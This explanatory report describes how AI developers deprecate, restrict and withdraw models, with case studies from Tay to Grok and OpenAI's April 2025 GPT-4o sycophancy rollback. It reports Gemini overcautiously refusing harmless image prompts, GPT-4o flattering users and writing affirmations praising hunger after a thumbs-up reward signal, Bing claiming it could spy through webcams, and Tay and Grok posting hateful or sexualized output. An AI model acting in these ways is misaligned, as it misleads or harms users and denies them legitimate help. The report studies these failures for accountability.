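# Selective deployment: how AI developers restrict, withdraw and retire models that behave inconveniently

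## What can a developer do with a model whose behavior it dislikes?

Selective deployment is an AI developer's choice of which versions of a model are available, to whom, in which products and for how long. Every developer makes such choices, mostly because old models occupy expensive computers that new ones need and few people still use them. But a developer can also use these powers on a model that has embarrassed it. Known cases range from the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft took offline in 2016 within a day of launch, to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in 2026 before releasing it. How much outsiders can find out about such a decision depends a good deal on how they had access to the model.

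### How people reach a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on the provider's computers and users can only send text and get text back. The provider can therefore cut off access overnight, and every program that relied on the model will get an error.

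An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer can take down the official copy, but other copies sit on public repositories such as Hugging Face and on private disks, so no single company can switch the model off, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out. On October 21, 2026, after three months' notice, Google stopped hosting 16 such models on its cloud, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It pointed customers to a way of running each model themselves, so they could keep using it. However, large models need costly hardware, and downloaded weights come without the extra software that a company adds to its own product.

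A developer can quickly change a model's system prompt or output filter without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's replies and blocks some of them before the user sees them.

Users can usually reach a hosted model in two ways. One is the consumer app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the company writes the system prompt and decides which models are available. The other is the API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to the model. API customers generally write their own system prompts and pick an exact version, so the API is better for putting the same question to the same model many times.

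Picking an exact version is harder than it sounds. Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models on its Foundry platform, distinguishes a model family (GPT-5) from a variant of a certain size (GPT-5-mini) and from a dated release. A fixed, dated release is a snapshot. A product name without a date may lead to different snapshots at different times: Google pointed the name "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Customers get lost in this. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether a shutdown notice for "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" covered only that snapshot or everything called GPT-5-mini. (OpenAI lists both the dated and the undated name for shutdown on December 11, 2026.)

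### Embarrassing behavior and harmful behavior

Inconvenient behavior is model behavior that damages its developer's reputation, costs the developer money or exposes it to legal risk, whether or not the behavior harms anyone.

A model's behavior can be embarrassing, harmful or both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. People laughed at the habit, but it hurt nobody. Attackers could do serious damage with a model that is good at breaking into computers, yet companies advertise this skill because it also finds flaws that defenders can then fix. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was both embarrassing and harmful. Fortune (2026) recalls criticism of it as "so agreeable as to be borderline sycophantic", and OpenAI conceded, in a statement that the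 programmer Simon Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency in its users. Many of those users loved the model for its warmth, so removing it was awkward too.

A developer has the same set of tools in all three situations.

### The options, from a new prompt to no release

The mildest remedy is to change something around the model, such as its system prompt, and leave the weights alone. One of OpenAI's fixes for its model's frequent mentions of goblins was a line in the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant. Everyone could still query GPT-5.5 after that, and a researcher who reached it with a different system prompt could still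 test for the behavior. Outsiders knew about the instruction because OpenAI had published Codex's code, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported. When a company keeps its prompts private, outsiders can only guess at such a change by comparing answers from before and after it.

A rollback replaces a model version with the one that preceded it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Users keep a working product, but the version that misbehaved is no longer available unless it also had its own snapshot in the API. Users tend to notice large changes in behavior but may miss small ones, which providers do not always promise to announce. Google promises to email customers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation, the company clarified in July 2026 that this applies to breaking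 changes, meaning changes that would stop existing software from working, which a change in tone would not do.

A developer may also remove a single feature and leave the rest of the model in service. OpenAI is doing this on its self-serve platform with fine-tuning, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. It closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and to organizations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model in July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's notice does not link the change to misbehavior. When a feature is removed, its users notice immediately, and everyone can still query the model. But researchers can no longer run experiments that depend on the feature, such as testing how easily further training undoes a model's safe behavior.

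A developer can restrict who may use a model, where, or for what. The simplest restriction is to exclude new users, as Google did in September 2026 when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, citing capacity. Microsoft reserves the right to limit new customers in particular regions. For models with strong hacking skills, companies vet each applicant. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a version of Gemini 4 Carbon for cybersecurity that only customers on an approved list can use, and OpenAI's *Changelog* announces two tiers of access for "approved defenders". Anthropic lets verified organizations use certain Claude models with some of the default restrictions on security work lifted, so two people can accurately report different behavior from the same model.

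Companies usually announce restrictions, so the public knows about them. Outsiders still test restricted models, but only if the developer chose them or they happened to sign up early. Developers also sometimes loosen restrictions. In November 2026, Google dropped the approval requirement for AlphaGenome, its model for analyzing DNA.

Removing a model from the app while keeping it in the API affects the public far more than it affects researchers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with no change in the API at that time. According to OpenAI, it made the same change to GPT-5.1 in March. Hong, in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the Claude app's menu on May 15, 2026, while API customers had it until November 30. Ordinary users see such a change immediately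 and often get little warning. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, ChatGPT's older models disappeared with no deprecation period, as Willison noted. Researchers can still study the model through the API, but without the app's system prompt and filters, which makes it harder to investigate what happened to someone who used the app.

At every developer, retirement ends all ordinary access to a model, and requests to it normally fail with an error that anyone can check. However, OpenAI says that some API customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown, so a model closed to the public may still be available to a paying company. Some providers also redirect requests to a successor instead of returning an error. Since October 8, 2026, requests to Gemini 3.7 Flash have automatically gone to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Microsoft did something similar in March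 2026, when it retired two GPT-4o snapshots and upgraded standard customers to GPT-5.1. Such a switch keeps software running, as intended, but a researcher who misses the announcement may publish one model's answers under another model's name.

After that, a developer can store the weights, encrypt them so that only a keyholder can run the model, or delete them. Outsiders cannot tell which it has done, because they get the same error message in each case. The developer can later restore the model from stored weights, or from encrypted ones if the key survives, but not once every copy has been deleted. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it has released publicly, but outsiders have to take such a promise largely on trust.

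Never releasing the model is the option that leaves the least to test, because only staff and any invited outside testers will ever have queried it. If the company says nothing, the public may have no sign that the model existed. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, there is at least a gap in the version numbers. The community-run list of product lifespans endoflife.date has entries for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

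### Lifecycle stages and notice periods

Most models leave service on a timetable. Deprecation, in the plainest usage, is the announcement that a developer will switch a model off, and retirement is the switching off. Withdrawal means taking a model or feature out of service outside any published schedule, for a time or for good. The large providers all publish their stages, beginning with Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which is the easiest to follow. As of early December 2026 they compare like this:

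| Provider | Stages | Notice before switch-off | What customers can do with a "deprecated" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active, legacy, deprecated, retired | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Keep using it until the retirement date |
| OpenAI | Active, deprecated, shutdown | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Keep using it until the shutdown date |
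| Google, Gemini API | Deprecated, shut down | Varies by model | Sometimes keep using it; sometimes a successor already answers |
| Google, cloud platform | Stable, retired | Date announced once a successor is out; new access closes one month before | For hosted open-weight models, keep running existing work |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Preview, generally available, legacy, deprecated, retired | At least 60 days; 30 days for previews | Keep using it if they already did; newcomers cannot start |

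The timetables also differ in length. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. On the day a model becomes generally available, Microsoft normally sets its retirement date for 18 months later, and it closes the model to new customers after 12 months.

The minimum notice periods have exceptions. OpenAI's apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement if it finds compliance or security problems in a model. A model pulled for its behavior could easily fall under either exception, so the published notice periods offer the least protection in the cases that matter most for oversight. Developers do not always meet the minimums in routine cases either. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. Three months is half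 its stated minimum for generally available models, and the notice cites no safety or compliance concern. Google moves faster still. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, after only seven weeks of general availability, and will start sending its requests to another model on December 15.

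A model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. As of mid-2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 from its platform on October 14, three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon also sets its own schedule for the Claude models it hosts. Whether a model can still be tested therefore depends on which company is hosting it.

The most confusing term is "deprecated", because its meaning varies between companies and even within Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI use it for a model that still works. Microsoft's current documentation uses it for a model that is closed to new customers, but in the documentation for its older portal it refers to a model that nobody, including existing customers, can newly deploy. In the status field that Microsoft's software returns to programmers, "Deprecated" means that the model no longer works, and a model that still works is marked "Deprecating".

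Gemini 2.5 Pro went through several of these states within four months. In early August 2026, Google removed the model's shutdown date from its documentation. On September 18, it closed the model to new users, saying the model was "not deprecated" and would remain in service until further notice. Google gave that notice on November 2, and since December 1 it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

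## How have companies withdrawn chatbots that embarrassed them?

In the best-known cases, between 2016 and 2026, Microsoft (twice), Scatter Lab, Meta, Google and xAI each stopped or restricted a chatbot without a notice period after it produced offensive, false or unsettling output. Some acted within hours, and none took longer than a few weeks. Their measures differed, so outsiders could still examine some of these systems but lost all access to others.

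### Tay (2016)

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay was an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24 that used people's replies to refine its conversation, as Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* explained a year later. On its first day, Tay posted racist and sexist messages, including Holocaust denial and insults to a prominent female game developer, as Ingram reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016).

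Microsoft silenced its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day, the research executive Peter Lee gave a fuller account in a Microsoft blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He apologized and took responsibility for not having foreseen the problem. He wrote that Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before launch, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the vulnerability was, how many accounts had exploited it or how Microsoft knew that they were working together.

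Critics thought Microsoft should have anticipated what happened to Tay. The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a short comment on Microsoft's apology, called both the outcome and Twitter users' treatment of Tay entirely predictable. An article from Santa Clara University also mentions criticism of Tay's creators for failing to anticipate the takeover.

The two accounts are compatible, since people can coordinate an attack that a careful company would have expected. Microsoft's post partly supports the critics. The company's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China, and Lee presented Tay as a test of whether such a chatbot would be as popular in "a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft therefore knew that its experience in China might not carry over, but still let strangers on Twitter shape what Tay wrote.

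The technical detail that Lee left out would help show how serious the mistake was. According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting users and later generated inflammatory conversations of its own. Microsoft might have needed only a small fix if most of the offensive tweets repeated what users had written, but the basic design was at fault if Tay had learned the material from them. Outsiders could not test either explanation because they had only the surviving tweets and other people's screenshots.

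Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released it five days later, on March 30, while testing it. Tay tweeted about drugs before the company shut it down again.

### Lee Luda (2020 to 2021)

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. Luda imitated a 20-year-old female student and was built from billions of messages between couples on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. More than 750,000 people used Luda within three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021).

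Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, used a racial slur for Black people and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021), which cites the Yonhap news agency. MLex's *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* cites local news reports that Luda had also revealed people's names and addresses in some conversations.

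On Monday, January 11, 2021, 19 days after the launch, Scatter Lab announced it was suspending the service. (Some reports count 20 days, and MLex dates the closure to Tuesday.) The company apologized for the discriminatory remarks and said it had dealt with hateful expressions whenever it found them during beta testing. According to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company planned to bring the service back "after a period of service improvement".

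By Friday, Scatter Lab had changed its plan and said it would discard the database and the learning algorithms behind Luda, The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) reported. The company had collected the messages through another of its products, Science of Love, which analyzed people's texts to tell them about their relationships. South Korea's privacy regulator had opened an investigation that week, and later in January about 400 people filed a class action over their data, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

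Koreans disagreed about whether to blame the company or the people who had goaded the chatbot. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* described Luda as "effectively hijacked by users". Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the car-sharing company Socar, argued that Scatter Lab should have taken precautions against hate speech before launch. The reported conversations support Lee's view, since asking a chatbot what it thinks of lesbians is not hijacking it, and the names and addresses probably came from the private messages that Scatter Lab had used for training.

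Scatter Lab published no technical account of how the filters on its chatbot Luda had failed. Deleting the data and the model would protect the people whose messages had gone into Luda, but it would also prevent anyone from studying why it produced slurs. Scatter Lab later relaunched a rebuilt Luda, but tests on it would reveal little about the version that 750,000 people had used.

### Galactica (2022)

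Galactica was Meta's language model for scientists. Meta trained it on data including 48 million scientific papers and promoted it as able to summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to a retrospective on AIPressRoom. The company opened a public demo on November 15, 2022, and took it down early on November 17. Most reports say the demo lasted three days, which is right only if the first and last days both count.

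Visitors soon found that Galactica wrote fluent nonsense. One got it to produce an encyclopedia entry about a made-up paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The demo also blocked some reasonable requests. The computer scientist Willie Agnew told Vice that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

Meta's official statement, reprinted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), gave no reason for the withdrawal. In it, Papers with Code, the Meta project behind the demo, thanked people for their feedback, said that it had "paused the demo for now" and offered the models to researchers who wanted to reproduce its results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

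LeCun's complaint fits the crushed-glass article, whose author was plainly trying to make the model look silly, but it does not fit Michael Black's test. Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, used Galactica as Meta had advertised, asking it about scientific subjects he knew. He found that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", and called this dangerous because people could use the model to produce convincing but false scientific papers. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, took the critics' side and quoted MIT Technology Review's verdict that Galactica "mindlessly spat out biased and incorrect nonsense".

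Inaccuracy alone does not explain why Meta withdrew Galactica. About two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and left it online, although it also stated falsehoods with confidence. Meta had presented Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, so its errors were more embarrassing and arguably more harmful. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

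Galactica is nevertheless the only one of the six withdrawn systems that researchers could keep studying properly. On November 29, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code, but *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* described the models as open only to researchers who asked. Under either account, specialists could still rerun Black's questions after Meta took down the public demo, which it did not bring back.

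### Bing's conversation limits (2023)

Microsoft had learned from Tay to start with a smaller audience. On February 7, 2023, it announced a preview of a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot (Microsoft, 2023), and gradually admitted people from a waiting list.

Within days, reporters were publishing strange conversations with the chatbot. It told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023). *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, includes a reply to The Verge about controlling Microsoft developers' webcams without their knowledge. The chatbot also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other.

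Before Microsoft imposed any limits on Bing, it published *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which says that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. The post suggests this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

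On February 17, ten days after launching the new Bing, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. Its post *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* says the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft's limits on Bing chats still drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and Microsoft acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back. On February 21, it raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*. By March 25, the limits were 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

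It was also unclear what Microsoft should have found before the launch. In a follow-up post, Microsoft attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically find such long, intricate sessions. According to its later paper *The new Bing* (2023), staff had explored GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, since late summer 2022, and experts had repeatedly tried to make the Bing application misbehave before the preview opened. The paper also describes an automated test in which one program plays the user, GPT-4 labels any harmful content in the conversation, and Microsoft calculates a score from the labels. Its passage on "conversational drift", the company's name for the problem, gives no measurements, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft had tested long conversations and missed the behavior or had never tested them.

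Outsiders could not check Microsoft's explanation either. Anyone in the preview could still use Bing, but Microsoft said the trouble started at around 15 questions, and it now limited chats to 5. By the time it allowed 20, it had been changing the system daily for weeks. A researcher who then got calm replies in a long chat could not have known whether the explanation had been right in February, because Microsoft might have changed something else since.

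### Gemini's images of people (2024)

Google disabled part of the image generation in its Gemini app about three weeks after adding it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked for historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many people complained the app refused to make images of white people. On February 22, 2024, Google stopped the app from generating any images of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The rest of the app stayed in service.

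Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Search, published an explanation the next day, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2 and tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He attributed the "embarrassing and wrong" images to two errors. The tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and over time the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts.

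Google's explanation was more specific than anything Microsoft had published about Tay, and it blamed Google's own choices instead of users, but it did not end the argument. Value The Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* called it a "partial explanation" and said the outcry came from users who saw an anti-white bias. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a clumsy but good-faith attempt at variety.

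Both sides could accept Raghavan's first point, since nobody disputed that Google had tuned the feature for diversity. The refusals are harder to explain, because general overcaution should have blocked requests for people of every ethnicity at similar rates, and critics said the app blocked requests for white people in particular. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted this but gave no refusal rates. An outsider could have checked with a few hundred matched prompts, such as his examples of "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". After February 22 the app refused both, so the test was no longer possible.

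Raghavan said Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on, but he would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing results. Google later let Gemini generate images of people again, using a newer image model.

### Grok (2025 and 2026)

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It answers questions in private chats and through an account on Musk's social network, X, where anyone can ask it questions and its replies are public.

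xAI updated the software around Grok's public account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, according to a company timeline quoted by The Post Millennial. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The faulty code ran for 16 hours before xAI removed it. The company froze the account that evening, but people could still chat with Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

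Late on Friday, July 11, xAI apologized and said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company said that the underlying language model was not at fault, and that it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", as quoted by Maginative. Musk had given a somewhat different reason earlier in the week, saying Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

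The Decoder called xAI's account a flimsy excuse. Musk had said that he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and in logs of its reasoning, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on contested subjects. xAI published Grok's system prompts, which is more than many companies do, but very little about its training data. While the public account was frozen, people could still test the model in private chats, which should have been free of such material if the model itself was sound. But good behavior in private would not have ruled out that the model needed only a slight push to produce such material, and outsiders could not rerun the faulty code to see how strong the push had been. Grok's account later resumed its public replies.

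In a second, much more serious incident, people on X asked Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress real women and children in photographs, and it complied. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers found Grok was making thousands of sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

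The British media regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and demanded an explanation by January 9 (Ofcom 2026). On January 9, Grok's image tools on X became available only to paying subscribers. Anyone could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app, as TechSpot pointed out, but the app did not display them publicly. The first restriction therefore did more to keep the images out of public view than to stop people from making them. It may still have spared some victims, since a public post spreads further than a private file and subscribers are easier to identify.

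Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later, xAI limited image editing for all users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). X said it was blocking such edits of real people where they are illegal, including in the UK. According to TechSpot, journalists at The Verge tried it there and could still undress images of real women.

On February 17, Ofcom announced that it would test Grok on X itself in February and March, using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Other press reports also cast doubt on the fix. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform, though these included old images as well as new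 ones. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented. The article does not say when those tests took place.

xAI blamed users for the images. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", and cites press reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Both the users and the company can be responsible, but the later tests weaken xAI's defense because by then it knew what people were asking for. xAI has not published a technical explanation like the one it gave in July 2025.

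Ofcom's inquiry was still open in early December 2026. Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and complaints on October 14, and promised a further update by the end of the year in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the inquiry covers Grok on X but not the separate app, because British online safety law does not apply to images a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange. The European Commission is also still investigating.

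### The six cases compared

| Case | Time until the company acted | Measure | Published cause | What outsiders could still test | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Within 16 hours of launch | Took it offline | An unnamed vulnerability | Nothing | Briefly, by accident |
| Lee Luda | 19 days after launch | Suspended it, then promised deletion | None in technical terms | Nothing | Yes, rebuilt |
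| Galactica | 2 days after launch | Closed the demo | None | The model itself | Demo did not return |
| Bing | 10 days after launch | Limited conversation length | Long chats confuse the model; it copies users' tone | Short chats only | Longer chats within weeks |
| Gemini images | About 3 weeks after launch | Disabled images of people | Tuning for diversity; excess caution | Everything except images of people | Yes, with a newer image model |
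| Grok, July 2025 | Within a day of the update | Froze public replies, removed code | Old instructions restored by mistake | Private chats | Yes |
| Grok, January 2026 | 4 days after Ofcom's first contact | Limited image tools in two steps | None | The restricted tools | Never fully withdrawn |

In the three earliest cases, the company switched off a whole service or demo. Since 2023 companies have preferred to keep the product running and cut back one function. OpenAI also kept ChatGPT in service when it rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, and Google left its Gemma model available to developers when it removed the model from a web tool later that year. These are too few cases to prove a trend, but one would have an obvious commercial reason, since Bing, Gemini and Grok were important products with competitors, while Tay and the Galactica demo were experiments.

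A narrow restriction can allow more outside scrutiny than a shutdown, depending on what the company restricts. Microsoft blocked long chats and Google blocked the generation of images of people, but researchers would have needed those features to check the companies' explanations. In January 2026, X and xAI left the image tools partly available, so journalists could show that the announced fix did not work. Switching off image generation altogether would have protected people better but left outsiders less to test.

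The companies or their leaders put part of the blame on users, except at Scatter Lab and Google. While a system is running, it is easy to test such a claim by asking ordinary questions and seeing whether the bad output still appears. Black did this with Galactica in the two days he had, but nobody can do it with Tay because it is no longer running.

All six systems also failed in public, whether on a social network, in a popular messaging app, in an open demo or in front of reporters. A company that quietly withdraws a model after a few business customers complain may leave no screenshots and face no questions from the press. These cases therefore cannot show how often developers withdraw models for inconvenient behavior, or how quickly they act when the failure isn't public.

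## Why was GPT-4o rolled back, restored and then retired?

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update had made the model flatter its users. In August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they protested. On February 13, 2026, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that few people still used it. By then a dozen lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for deaths or psychological harm, and the plaintiffs' lawyers traced much of that harm to GPT-4o.

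### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed its personality several times over the following year. The update that it finished rolling out on Friday, April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem went beyond compliments: GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT complied, and one of the affirmations it wrote praised "the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

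OpenAI traced the change to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores each answer with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

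The company called this an early assessment. It had combined several changes that each looked good alone, and it did not publish an experiment that removed them one at a time to see which had caused the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways, but it had no test for sycophancy:

- Automated tests of math, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
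- Expert staff spent hours talking with the model. None of them named sycophancy as a problem, but some disliked the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.
- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI was therefore approving the model on much the same kind of evidence it had used to train it. Only the expert testers had noticed anything wrong. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against the good results and launched the model, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

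Feedback that the model seemed "slightly off" was a weak reason to delay the launch, but the lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that it was researching emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks covered neither.

OpenAI watched users' reactions to the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

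OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the end of April, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer explanation of May 2, which is the source of most of the details above, and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

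In the longer post, OpenAI disclosed things that outsiders could not have discovered by questioning the model, including the new reward signal and the overruled doubts. It also promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time.

OpenAI published almost no numbers. It did not say how heavily it had weighted the thumbs-up signal, how many testers had objected or how often each version flattered people. Researchers cannot measure the flattery themselves now, because the three dated API snapshots of the full-size text model listed in OpenAI's notices are all from 2024 and predate the April 2025 update.

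### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without warning. Users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised on X to give "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o (TechBriefly, 2026).

OpenAI later said it restored GPT-4o because some paying users had told it they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in which users can adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

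OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August because users approved of it, although it had concluded in May that users' approval could mislead it about a model. According to a VentureBeat article on GPT-4o's removal from the API, a commentator named Terre considered the model fundamentally unsafe. He thought the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem, since GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

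Terre's argument fits some protesters better than others. Fortune quotes a user who wrote that other models say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". People also defend software because their work depends on it. The campaign revived in 2026 under the hashtag #keep4o and also drew attention to accessibility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. A count of angry posts cannot distinguish users who had grown dependent on the model from those who simply found it useful.

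### Retirement in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days. It said that the improvements to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in place, that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people use.

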